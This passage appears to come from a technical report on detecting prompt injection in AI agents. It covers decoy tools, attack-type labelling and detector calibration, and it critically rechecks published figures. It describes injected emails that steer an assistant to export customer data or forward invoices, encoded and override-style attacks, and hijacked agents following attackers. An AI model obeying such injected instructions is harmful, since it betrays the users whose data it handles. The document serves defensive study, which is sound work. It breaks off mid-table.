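A developer can give an agent a fake tool that no legitimate task would call, such as an administrator's console, and treat any call to it as a sign that the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The fake tool is in the model's context at every step because it is on the agent's list of tools. A planted credential can raise an alarm only if the agent opens the file that contains it, and many agents never do.

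### From the tool list to the alarm

The model doesn't run tools itself. It writes out the call it wants, and a separate program runs the call and returns the result. A fake tool uses this arrangement as follows:

1. The developer writes a name, a description and a set of parameters for the fake tool and adds it to the list of real ones.
2. The model reads the whole list, the user's request and any tool outputs so far.
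3. The model writes a call.
4. Before running the call, the program compares the tool's name with its record of fakes.
5. If the name matches, the program raises an alarm and returns an error or some invented data.

Writing H for the set of fake tools and c for a call, the rule is:

alarm if name(c) ∈ H

The rule needs no second run of the model and no threshold. Obfuscating the injection doesn't evade the rule, because the agent has to write the tool's exact name to call it, even if the injection is in Base64 or in a language the defender can't read.

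Suppose the email assistant's tool list includes a fake tool called `export_all_user_data`, and a stranger's email asks for a copy of every customer record. The assistant has no real tool for that, so it may well call the fake one. If the email instead asks it to forward the latest invoice to an outside address, the assistant will use its real `send_email` tool, which won't trigger an alarm. A fake tool is therefore useful mainly against injections that ask for something the real tools can't do. It also can't detect an injection that only changes what the agent writes to the user.

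Developers have to decide what happens after a call to a fake tool raises an alarm. Beelzebub's *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots* introduces an open-source set of fake tools that report success and return invented account details. This could keep an attack going while staff study it, but after a false alarm the invented details might end up in the user's answer. Decoy, a similar product, cuts the agent off from its other tools for ten minutes. An optional setting makes one alarm pause every agent, so a single email that leads one agent to a fake tool could stop all of them.

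### Two forerunners

The idea appeared soon after OpenAI began letting developers attach functions, as it then called tools, to a prompt. Neuse's *Preventing prompt injections with Honeypot functions* describes a service that takes the name of a country and returns the weather in its capital. The agent behind it could also load web pages. Instead of a country, a visitor could type a request to load a private address on the company's server, and the agent might return the contents.

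Neuse's company, WunderGraph, began running each visitor's text through a separate agent first. This agent could call a function that it had no legitimate reason to call. If it tried to call the function, the program rejected the text. When the text was "Germany", the agent didn't call the function, and the program passed the text to the real agent.

This is closer to known-answer detection than to a fake tool in a working agent, and it has the same weakness, which is that a text may affect the test and the application differently. It is also suitable only for input that should never lead to a function call. If a user types "email the report to Ana", the application should call a function, but the test would reject the request. "Germany" is the only legitimate input that Neuse shows passing the test.

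The security company CyberArk put its decoys among the working agent's own tools. InfoQ's *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* (2026) quotes Niv Rabin, a software architect at CyberArk, who calls them honeypot actions. They do nothing except show that the model chose them. Their descriptions match suspicious requests, such as attempts to learn the agent's instructions or internal workings. An agent picks the tool whose description best fits a request, so choosing a decoy in effect classifies the request as suspicious.

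Rabin considers data from outside sources the real weak point, and CyberArk protects against it mainly with methods other than decoys. A language model checks all incoming data for anything that resembles an instruction. It rechecks old data together with new data because an attacker can split an instruction into pieces that look harmless separately. Rassul and Rashid note that Rabin did not test his decoys against indirect injection, the main subject of their work on AgentShield.

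Some decoys instead target hacking agents that attackers run. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky use decoys to lure and expose such agents on a network. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy web service that caught these agents 100% of the time on the company's own test networks. But hacking agents search networks for things to use, so we can infer little from Thinkst's result about how often a hijacked assistant would call a fake tool.

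### Choosing a name

A fake tool has to attract a hijacked agent without attracting a normal one, and developers disagree about how to name it. Rassul and Rashid say the names must be obviously malicious, so that a normal agent never calls one of the tools by accident. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a paper about the open-source detector prompt-shield, Munirathinam (2026) chose names that suggest special access to a system. Beelzebub recommends tools that look legitimate and attractive, while Decoy recommends tools that are "plausibly useful but never optimal".

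| System | Some of its fake tools |
|---|---|
| AgentShield | `export_all_user_data`, `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, `system_admin_console` |
| prompt-shield | `admin_shell`, `internal_debug_console`, `system_key_dump` |
| Beelzebub | `user-account-manager`, `system-log` |
| Decoy | `access_credentials`, `execute_command`, `read_file`, `send_email` |

A normal agent will hardly ever call a fake tool named `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, but a hijacked agent may not call it either. A real tool fits most injected tasks better, and a model with good safety training may refuse to use a tool whose name describes a crime.

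Both hijacked and well-behaved agents should be more likely to call fake tools with more ordinary names. `user-account-manager` is described as a tool that can reset passwords, so an office assistant could reasonably call it when a user asks for a new password. `send_email` and `read_file` are named after tasks that many assistants do all day. According to Decoy's documentation, a well-behaved agent never triggers a fake tool, but the documentation also says the ten-minute pause ends automatically so that agents recover from false positives.

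Even some of AgentShield's tool names aren't obviously malicious. If a user asks for a backup of everything in her account, the agent might call `export_all_user_data`. Neither paper compares the two styles of name on the same attacks, so choosing between them is still a matter of judgement.

### AgentShield's three checks

AgentShield applies three checks to every tool call before it runs. One detects calls to the three fake tools in the table, which only return an error. Another searches the call's parameters for five planted credentials: a key for an online service, an administrator's password, a database connection string, an internal web address and the location of a login key. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype didn't search these parameters.

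The last check is an allowlist, a list of approved values. The agent may send money only to known accounts, email only approved domains and open only approved web addresses. An allowlist is an ordinary security rule rather than a decoy, because it contains nothing false. A user's request can violate it without any injection, for instance by asking the agent to pay a new supplier.

Rassul and Rashid tested the system on AgentDojo with 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. They produced the Kurdish and Arabic versions with translation software, and a native speaker reviewed them. Of the prompts, 48 were adaptive. The other 128 each ran in AgentDojo's four environments (banking, messaging, travel and office work), which made 512 runs for each of four models.

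| Model | Runs with an alarm | Alarms from fake tools | Alarms from the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

A detector that watches an agent's behaviour cannot detect an injection the agent ignores, which makes the overall rates look low. Rassul and Rashid therefore put more weight on the share of successful attacks that raised an alarm. They report 117 of 129 (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and 125 of 125 on GPT-5-mini. They give no such rate for Llama or DeepSeek, saying that too few attacks succeeded.

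Most of the alarms in the table came from the allowlist, which raised 458, compared with 82 for the fake tools. If each of those 82 came from a different run, the fake tools raised an alarm in about 4% of the 2,048 attempts. The rate ranged from zero on Llama to 11.5% on GPT-5-mini. The main results therefore mostly support keeping a list of approved recipients. Rassul and Rashid don't report how many successful attacks the fake tools would have caught without the allowlist.

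GPT-5-mini's 59 calls still suggest that a fairly capable model will sometimes use a tool with a suspicious name. Rassul and Rashid don't report which of the three tools it called. If it was nearly always `export_all_user_data`, the calls would be weak evidence that the model would use tools with more blatant names.

### Counts that don't agree

The counts of successful attacks are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Rassul and Rashid also measured how often attacks succeeded with no defence, again over 512 runs per model. The rate for GPT-4o-mini was 10.0%, or about 51 attacks, rather than the 129 counted. For GPT-5-mini it was zero, so it is unclear what the 125 successful attacks on that model were. DeepSeek's rate was higher than GPT-5-mini's, at 7.2%, but Rassul and Rashid reported a detection rate for GPT-5-mini and not for DeepSeek.

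The difference might come from two definitions of success. The success rates may count only agents that completed the attacker's action, while the larger counts may include agents that only began to follow the injection. But if calling a fake tool or trying an unapproved recipient was enough to count as following it, the same action would count as both a success and a detection, and a detection rate of 100% would mean very little. Rassul and Rashid don't explain how they decided which agents had followed the injection.

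The reported alarm counts are also inconsistent. A rate of 35.6% on GPT-4o-mini means about 182 runs with an alarm, but the fake tools and the allowlist account for at most 135. The planted credentials are the only other possible source, yet Rassul and Rashid write that these didn't trigger in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files that contained them. They say the credentials did catch attacks aimed at stealing credentials, but give no figures.

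Rassul and Rashid's description of the results also differs from their table. They call fake tools the main signal on GPT-5-mini and report calls to them in 19.4% of runs, but the table implies at most 11.5% and shows more than twice as many alarms from the allowlist. They say that only the planted credentials raised alarms on Llama, but the table lists 105 allowlist alarms for that model. The paper therefore gives no dependable figure for what the decoys contribute, although this doesn't mean that AgentShield doesn't work. Rassul and Rashid have released their prompts and code, so someone else could repeat the test and recount the alarms.

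### False alarms and other languages

Rassul and Rashid tested for false alarms by running all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks five times on GPT-4o-mini without an attack. They got no alarms in the 485 runs and report a 95% interval of 0% to 0.79% for the true rate. This interval treats the runs as independent, although a task that causes no alarm once will probably cause none the next time. If the repeats add almost no information, the evidence is closer to 97 runs, and the upper limit is about 3.8%. Rassul and Rashid did not test the other three models for false alarms.

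The result also depends on how complete the allowlist was. To raise no alarms during the clean runs, it must have included every recipient the agent tried to pay or write to. That is feasible in a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, but real users pay new suppliers and write to new people. The fake tools should need less upkeep, since their false alarms don't depend on who the user deals with.

Checking tool calls should have a clear advantage in languages that text classifiers handle badly. Rassul and Rashid tested a ProtectAI classifier that flagged 97.6% of Kurdish attacks but also 97.5% of clean Kurdish texts. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had no false alarms but flagged only about 1% of attacks in any language.

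AgentShield's results varied less between languages. On GPT-4o-mini, 45.3% of English attacks raised an alarm, compared with 39.1% of Arabic ones, 34.4% of Kurdish ones and 32.8% of those that mixed English and Kurdish. The gap between English and Kurdish is therefore 10.9 percentage points, not the 6.4 given in the paper. The paper's figure may come from repeated trials in two of the environments. On Llama and DeepSeek, the gap was about 2 points. A lower alarm rate in Kurdish could mean that AgentShield missed more hijacked agents, or that the model obeyed fewer Kurdish injections. AgentDojo's user tasks are in English, so the zero false positive rates listed for Kurdish and Arabic seem to be inferred from the design.

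The choice of attacks mattered more than the language. Rassul and Rashid also combined AgentShield with spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it. On GPT-4o-mini, 71.9% of 160 runs raised an alarm, about double the rate in the main test. These runs used only 80 of the prompts, and only in the banking and messaging environments. Spotlighting probably did not cause the increase, because by itself it slightly raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, from 10.0% to 13.3%.

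### Attackers who know about the traps

Each of the 48 adaptive prompts assumed an attacker who knew only that some defence existed, who knew the names of the fake tools, or who knew how all three checks worked. Each prompt ran three times in each of three languages on each of the four models. This makes 1,728 runs, but the published counts add up to 1,722.

| Model | Successful attacks | Detected | Calls to fake tools |
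|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 16 |

AgentShield detected every successful attack on the two commercial models, a result Rassul and Rashid emphasise. All 43 of those attacks were against GPT-4o-mini, since none succeeded against GPT-5-mini. Even if the 43 were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 8%, at the 95% confidence level. On the two open models, AgentShield missed 7 of 41 successful attacks, or 17%. Rassul and Rashid trace all seven misses to two gaps in the allowlist, which they consider fixable.

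The table shows that GPT-5-mini called fake tools 52 times, so it must have followed some of the injections at least partway. Yet they also write that the model refused every attack before it could do anything. The fake tools do nothing, which may be why none of these runs counted as a successful attack.

Some of the prompts warned the agent that a certain tool was a trap, but how often those warnings worked is unknown. Rassul and Rashid say the agents called fake tools 87 times despite the warning, and conclude that warnings can't be relied on to keep an agent away from a trap. However, 87 is the total for all the adaptive runs, and many of those prompts contained no warning. The paper's example prompt from the least informed attacker even asks the agent to run a fake tool by name, which would set off the alarm and which an attacker who knew what the tool was would never do.

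People wrote all of these prompts by hand, and Rassul and Rashid leave attacks optimized by an algorithm for later work. They acknowledge that AgentShield can't detect a hijacked agent that uses only real tools with approved values. They also tried to repeat the evaluation on another benchmark, InjecAgent, but fewer than 1% of its attacks succeeded on current models, which left almost nothing to detect.

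### A classifier trained on the traps' alarms

Training a classifier to recognise hijacked agents usually requires people to label examples. Rassul and Rashid avoided this by labelling a run as hijacked if the agent called a fake tool. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 30 features of each run. The features include how many tools the agent called, whether those tools read or wrote data, and whether the agent gathered data before writing any.

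The classifier reached an F1 of 0.996 on runs held back from training, with no false positives among 525 clean runs. Its F1 was 0.990 on Llama and DeepSeek after training on only the GPT models, and 0.997 on the other languages after training on only English attacks.

These scores are less informative than they seem, because the test labels came from traps too. A classifier that does well on them can predict which runs set off a trap, but AgentShield already detects those runs without it. The classifier would be more useful if it could recognise a hijacked agent that avoided the traps, but Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that their evaluation leaves out such cases because their method can't label them.

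The paper cites the classifier's transfer between models as evidence that it has learned something general. But a call to a fake tool may leave similar traces on any model, such as an extra call that returns an error. If the 30 features reflect those traces, a classifier that had learned only to recognize them would also transfer well.

The contents of the transfer test are also unclear. The two tables of results above show only 28 calls to fake tools on Llama and DeepSeek combined. With no false positives, an F1 of 0.990 requires at least 49 hijacked runs, because a single miss among fewer runs would give a lower score. The test must have included other runs or alarms from the other checks, although the paper describes the training labels as coming from fake tools alone.

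A better test would have been to run the classifier on successful attacks that set off no alarm. AgentDojo checks separately whether an injected task succeeded, and Rassul and Rashid count 12 such attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the main test and seven more in the adaptive runs. Results on those 19 cases would have given a first indication of whether the classifier adds anything to the traps, but the paper includes none.

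### The honeypot check in prompt-shield

prompt-shield is a free Python package that developers can add to an application to scan text for injections. prompt-shield's *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications* describes an early version with 22 detectors that look for known attack patterns, plus a trained classifier. The package keeps a store of attacks it has blocked, compares new text with them, and combines the detectors' results into a single verdict. By July 2026 it loaded 34 detectors by default.

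Several newer detectors use ideas from other fields. One compares the writing style of neighbouring passages, on the theory that a document with an injection has two authors. Another adapts biologists' algorithm for aligning molecular sequences to recognise known attacks that have been altered with synonyms or extra words. A third feature, which is off by default, lowers the alarm threshold for any source that repeatedly sends text scoring just below it.

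The honeypot check uses five tool names by default, the three in the table above plus `sudo_execute_raw` and `priv_esc_helper`. Developers can replace them with their own. The check raises an alarm with a confidence score of 1.0 if the record of the agent's calls includes one of the names, and with a score of 0.95 if one of them appears as a separate word in the text it scans.

Only the check on calls uses the fake tools as decoys. The search for names examines text, not the agent's actions, so it can't distinguish an attack from a document that merely mentions a fake tool. A security manual that explains the package would set it off, as would technical notes for a company whose real software includes a program called `admin_shell`. Developers can choose whether to add the five tools to their agent's list. If they don't, the agent never sees the tools and has little reason to call them, which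 leaves mostly the search for their names.

Munirathinam claims "one hundred percent precision" for calls to the fake tools, because no harmless request should lead to one. That holds only if agents behave as they should, but agents make mistakes. In Ghifiardi's trial, for example, a legitimate agent used a fake key.

When attacks are rare, even a few mistaken calls can make up a large share of a fake tool's alerts. Suppose an agent does 100,000 jobs and attackers hijack ten of them. If the fake tool catches two of the ten, and the agent calls it by mistake in two clean jobs, half of the four alerts are false and the precision is 50%. A mistake rate that low, about one in 50,000, would almost certainly not have shown up in AgentShield's 485 clean runs.

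There is even less evidence for prompt-shield's check. Munirathinam reports twenty unit tests, which are small programs that confirm the code does what its author intended. They cover both kinds of alarm and the different formats agent software uses to record tool calls. They can show that the check recognises a fake tool's name in a record, but they don't measure how often a hijacked agent would call the tool or how often a normal agent would call it by mistake. Munirathinam left the check out of the paper's benchmark comparison because the check needs recorded tool calls and the comparison used only text.

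## Sorting attacks into types

Many detectors output only yes or no. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) describes Lakera Guard, Azure AI Prompt Shield and a ProtectAI classifier this way. Some detectors also label the type of attack, because the person handling an alarm usually wants to know more, such as whether the attacker was after customer data or how they disguised the request.

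### How a detector assigns a type

The simplest method assigns each rule to a category. A rule that searches for sentences telling the model to disregard its instructions is labeled "instruction override", and one that searches for Base64 is labeled "obfuscation". Munirathinam does this for all of prompt-shield's detectors. A small function takes the name of the detector that raised the alarm and the evidence it found, and returns one of nine attack families. The families stay the same when he adds or replaces a detector, so companies don't have to rewrite their policies. Anyone can trace a label back to the rule that produced it, but an attack that matches no rule gets no label.

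A trained classifier can instead have several outputs, one for each type of attack. Meta's PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, but their names are misleading. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper separate from the prompt-shield package, reports that PromptGuard labelled the word "hello!" an injection. PromptGuard's developers explained that the "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection, so the paper used that label in its tests instead of the "injection" label.

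A developer can also ask a language model to name the technique. *RedVisor* (2026) gives a model five categories and requires it to quote the suspicious words before explaining its choice. Damianakis and Psounis had a model label 8,663 attacks in a similar way, picking every technique that applied from a fixed list and quoting the words that showed it. More than 99.5% of the quotations matched the attack text exactly. The first author labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. The model's F1 against his labels was 0.97 for six broad classes and 0.92 for the narrower techniques. However, he had helped to design the categories. The texts also came from collections of attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would find a technique in a clean email.

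### A layer for each kind of attack

Another approach is to build a separate layer for each kind of attack and use the layer that raises the alarm as a rough guide to type. Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz (2026), in *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, a paper in the *Journal of Computing Theories and Applications* (JCTA), propose three layers:

- **Rules** block obvious attacks that contain banned terms, well-known attack phrases or pieces of code.
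- **Semantic analysis** looks for disguised or reworded attacks. It compares the text's meaning with that of known attacks and also runs a trained classifier.
- **Behavioural analysis** checks the application's output and tool calls for signs that an attack has already worked.

Each layer produces a score s_i and has its own threshold τ_i. The framework also computes a weighted total, R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃. It blocks the text if any layer's score exceeds its threshold or if R exceeds an overall threshold τ, and it sends borderline cases for further checking.

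The layers run in order and stop at the first alarm, so they provide limited information about an attack's type. If an email contains both a familiar attack phrase and an encoded passage, the rules block it as an obvious attack and the semantic layer never examines the encoding.

Prakash and colleagues used a public collection of 662 prompts from the company deepset, 546 for training and 116 for testing. Of the test prompts, 60 were injections and 56 were clean. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

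| System | Injections caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 56 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.966 |
| Rules and semantic layer | 57 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.974 |
| All three layers | 57 of 60 | 1 of 56 | 0.983 | 0.950 | 0.966 |

The behavioural layer caught no extra attacks and added a false alarm. The first two layers together caught only one more attack than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The two layers' scores are also identical to the classifier's at the end of its training, so the rules made no visible difference. The paper seems to have tracked that training on the same 116 prompts, which could make the final scores slightly too favourable.

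The paper gives no scores by type, so it doesn't show that each layer catches the attacks it is meant for. The behavioural layer has the least support. The deepset collection contains prompts but no model outputs or tool calls, and the paper doesn't explain what outputs this layer examined. Prakash and colleagues intend the layer to catch attacks like the one Choudhary and colleagues used against known-answer detection, but the collection dates from 2023, two years before that attack.

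### Why the labels overlap

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, publishes five categories for its prompt injection evaluator:

- **Simple instruction:** the prompt is a single harmful request.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt contains invented exchanges for the model to imitate.
- **Impersonation:** the user asks the model to play another character.
- **Obfuscation:** the user encodes or splits up the words.
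- **Context switching:** the user tries to change the context in which the model works, for example by telling it to drop its earlier instructions.

Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to act as the company's payments clerk, ignore its instruction to summarise, and forward an invoice to an address written with digits in place of letters. This email fits three types in Splunk's scheme: impersonation, context switching and obfuscation.

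A classifier that must choose one label typically turns its raw scores a_i into shares that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(a_i) / Σ exp(a_j)

If the raw scores are 3 for each of the three correct labels and −3 for the other two, each correct label gets about 0.33. The classifier appears unsure, although it has found strong evidence for all three. Scoring each label separately avoids this:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i))

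Each correct label now gets 0.95 and each of the others gets 0.05. A developer can report every label above a threshold.

Emails like this one are typical. Damianakis and Psounis found that only 38.3% of 4,663 attack templates from benchmarks belonged to just one of their six classes. More than 99% manipulated the instruction itself in some way, so a detector limited to one label per attack could almost always be right by choosing that label every time. Damianakis and Psounis therefore label stretches of text instead of whole attacks.

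*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, gives each attack a single label. A program tries six categories in a fixed order and stops at the first match. Instruction override comes first, contextual manipulation fourth and encoded attacks fifth, so an encoded attack that also contains a sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions counts as an override. Two people independently labelled 150 of the texts and agreed on 81% of them.

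Papers also use similar names for different attacks. Splunk's "context switching" includes what Liu and colleagues call "context ignoring." Shire and Kim use "contextual manipulation" for attacks that build a false context without an explicit override, which is close to this report's definition of "context manipulation." *AttackEval* uses "context tampering" for a false claim that the task is complete, while Damianakis and Psounis would class a fake completion as an imitation of a trusted source. In *RedVisor*, "obfuscation" means using control characters to set a command apart. Detection rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

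### What rules catch

Munirathinam tested prompt-shield's rules on three benchmarks that he had not used to design them. The benchmarks were the attack families of Liu and colleagues, the injection tests in Garak (a scanner for language model weaknesses), and InjecAgent, which hides injections in tool outputs. For these tests, he turned off the trained classifier and the newer detectors for writing style and altered attack phrases.

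| Benchmark | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | 64.0% |
| Garak | 5,968 | 55.2% |
| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 85.2% |

The rates differed much more between kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Average detected | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit override | about 92% | 78.5% and 100% |
| Data theft | about 99% | 95.8% and 100% |
| Subtle indirect injection | about 37% | 11.7% and 75.4% |

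Munirathinam says detection of subtle indirect injections levels off at 35–45%. The detection rates for the relevant attacks from Liu and colleagues (40%) and InjecAgent (38.8%) fall within that range, but the rules caught only 12% to 32% of the Garak attacks he cites. He doesn't say which test produced the 75.4% in his table.

The rules look for phrases telling the model to disregard its instructions, outside web addresses and account details, so they miss injections that read like ordinary requests. They scored 128 out of 200 on Liu and colleagues' attacks, which matches the total they would get by catching all 80 texts with a disregard sentence and 40% (48) of the other 120. Those 120 include the fake completions, a form of context manipulation.

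Munirathinam's categories mix different properties of an attack. An override is a technique, data theft is a goal, and "indirect" describes how the text reached the model. Every InjecAgent attack is indirect, including the data thefts that the rules nearly always caught. The subtle attacks therefore seem to have been hard to detect because of their wording rather than how they reached the model.

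Another test found indirect injections easier to catch than direct ones. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) studied a defence for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. In one configuration, the defence caught 67% of 2,676 indirect injections and 39% of 717 direct ones. In another, it caught 97% of the indirect injections and 87% of the direct ones. The test set had 31 type labels, but some were different spellings of the same type, and most of the rest had only about five examples each.

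Munirathinam also wrote injections in the style of the business documents around them and tested six from each of five families. This time he used the rules and the newer detectors without the trained classifier. These methods caught every injection that tried to steal data, misuse a tool or change the model's role, but only three of the six overrides and one of the six attempts to get the model's instructions. Six examples are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the 92% for overrides depended heavily on familiar phrases.

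These rates mean little without a false positive rate. When testing on the attacks from Liu and colleagues, Munirathinam checked for false alarms with only eight clean prompts. None raised an alarm, but the true rate of false alarms could still be above 30%.

### What trained classifiers catch

Shire and Kim trained two neural classifiers, based on the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and measured their recall for each of the six types. Recall ranged from 95.8% to 100% and was lowest for direct overrides, so contextual manipulation and encoded attacks were no harder to catch.

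These rates are probably optimistic, because the test attacks came from the same sources as the training attacks. Encoded attacks were scarce, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the ones they had. The results by type cover only the two classifiers that Shire and Kim trained, so they don't show how well ready-made classifiers detect contextual manipulation.

They did test ready-made detectors on 405 obfuscated attacks, which used digits for letters, look-alike letters or invisible characters.

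| Detector | All test attacks caught | Obfuscated attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 91% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42% | 48% |

Three of the four did slightly better on the obfuscated attacks, perhaps because odd spelling is itself a clue. DeBERTa-PI had high detection rates, but it also flagged 80% of a set of clean prompts that resemble attacks. The two neural classifiers that Shire and Kim trained caught about 99% of the obfuscated attacks, but their training data included the same disguises. All these disguises change individual characters, so the results are a poor guide to how well a detector handles an instruction written entirely in Base64.

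Language models acting as judges vary more. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) asked three small models for a yes-or-no verdict on 5,000 attacks from the email contest and on a set of jailbreaks. Gemma 3 caught 96% of the email attacks and 99% of the jailbreaks, but flagged 58% of the clean prompts that came with the jailbreaks. Llama 3.3 caught 60% of each. Phi-4-mini caught 17% of the email attacks and 48% of the jailbreaks, so an average over both sets would overstate how well it detects injected emails.

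An overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in 5% of benchmark templates but in 69% of a sample of 4,000 templates from the email contest. A detector that catches 90% of ordinary attacks and 30% of obfuscated ones would catch 87% of attacks in the benchmark mix and 49% in the contest mix. AgentDojo and InjecAgent contain no attacks that give the model a new character or a fictional setting, so results on them don't show how well a detector catches such attacks.

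A classifier trained to recognise attack types could instead learn the style of one benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis had a program group the 4,663 templates by similarity without showing it their labels. Two templates with the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. The rate for random pairs was 15%. The program was not a trained type classifier, but the result is a reason to test one on benchmarks it has not trained on.

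### What a decoy reveals about type

A call to a fake tool gives some evidence of what the attacker wanted. If the email assistant calls `export_all_user_data`, the injection probably asked for a large amount of customer data. A call to `admin_shell` suggests an attempt to control the system. The call's arguments may add details, such as where to send the data. But an agent picks the closest tool on its list, which may not match the request exactly.

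The call doesn't show how the instruction arrived or how it was disguised. A Base64 passage in an email and a plain sentence on a web page could lead to the same call. To identify the technique, someone has to search what the agent read before the call, and a text classifier or language model can help.

Other alarms give clues about the attacker's goal. A leaked canary word suggests that the attacker wanted the model's instructions, and a leaked fake password suggests credentials. MELON's alarm comes from a matching tool call, so it can identify the outside address even when the agent uses its real email tool.

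A missing key in known-answer detection reveals much less about the type of attack. It suggests that the detection model followed an instruction in the text, but doesn't show which one. The rest of the output sometimes contains a clue, such as the answer to an injected question, so saving all of it can help a developer identify the type.

### Using the label after an alarm

Staff can use the attack's channel to decide where to look first. After a direct injection, they can examine the user's account and earlier messages. After an indirect one, the user is probably a victim, and staff urgently need to find the email or web page that carried the injection and any other agents that have read it. If the goal was data theft, they should check what the agent sent out and replace any passwords it could read.

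An attack's technique is more useful for repairing the defence. Damianakis and Psounis match each of their attack classes with a kind of countermeasure. For example, decoding text before checking it helps against obfuscation, and marking the trusted parts of the prompt helps against text that imitates them. If most missed attacks are encoded, a developer should work on decoding before adding more rules to catch sentences that tell the model to disregard its instructions.

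Labels also let a company count attacks over time. Splunk recommends its evaluator for tracking attack patterns and keeping records for security reviews. But when a language model is the judge, the evaluator returns only true or false with an explanation, so someone has to extract the category from the explanation before counting it.

prompt-shield can apply a different policy to each attack family. It can block the text, let it through with a warning, or put it in a form that marks it as quoted material. This is risky if each attack gets only one label, because an attacker could add a phrase that moves his email into a family with a milder policy. With separate labels, the program can apply the strictest policy that any of them calls for.

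## What a confidence score means

A company can also use a confidence score to decide what happens to an email. It might block any email that scores above 0.9, send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a member of staff, and pass the rest. This policy treats the score as the probability that the email contains an injection, but detectors produce their scores in very different ways, and some scores aren't probabilities.

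### Where the number comes from

A trained classifier divides a total of 1 among its labels, and the score p is the share it gives to "injection". Training moves p towards 1 for the injections in the training set and towards 0 for the clean texts. p is therefore an estimate for texts like the ones in the training set, and it may be badly wrong for others.

A language model acting as judge can state its confidence as a number. In the eBay study *From Detection to Decision* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the probability of an attack, a verdict and a short reason. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Biswas instead asked an open model whether a text contained an injection and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. That method works less well if the judge reasons before it answers, probably because the reasoning has already settled the verdict. *When Are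 Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning model that checks images and text for harmful content, with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1.

Some scores measure similarity. One of prompt-shield's detectors compares a text with 187 known attack phrases. It adds 3 points for each matching word and 2 for a synonym, and subtracts 1 for a mismatch or a gap. It then normalises the total and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.6. Like MELON's 0.8, this threshold is a degree of similarity, not a 60% chance of an attack.

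A developer can also choose the score. For example, prompt-shield's honeypot check assigns 1.0 to a call to a fake tool and 0.95 to a mention of one. Munirathinam reports no measurements to support either number.

The word "confidence" can also confuse readers because its meaning varies. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses it for the probability of whichever verdict the detector gives, max(p, 1 − p). An email with p = 0.02 would then count as clean with a confidence of 0.98, whereas a score of 0.98 in prompt-shield would mean nearly the opposite.

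### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if, among all the emails it scores at 0.8, about 80% contain injections. To check this, researchers sort texts into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that really were injected. Here is an invented test with 100 emails, 24 of them injected:

| Score | Emails | Injected | Share injected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
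| 0.1 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of emails in each group. With n_b emails in group b and N in total,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |average score in b − share injected in b|

For the table, this is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.11. Some papers group texts by confidence in the verdict and compare that confidence with accuracy, so ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable.

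The Brier score compares each email's score p_i with the truth y_i, which is 1 for an injected email and 0 for a clean one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here it is about 0.15. Zero is perfect for both measures.

A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. A program that gave all 100 emails a score of 0.24 would have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't tell injected emails from clean ones. Its Brier score would be 0.18, worse than that of the detector in the table, because the Brier score also measures how well a detector separates the two groups.

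### Measurements on injection detectors

Lan and colleagues compared several detectors, including Jev and Prompt Guard 2, on 47,611 texts. Jev is a model from the company TypeSafe, trained to produce calibrated probabilities. Prompt Guard 2 is Meta's classifier, and they used the larger version, which has 86 million parameters.

| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Average score of missed attacks |
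|---|---|---|---|---|---|
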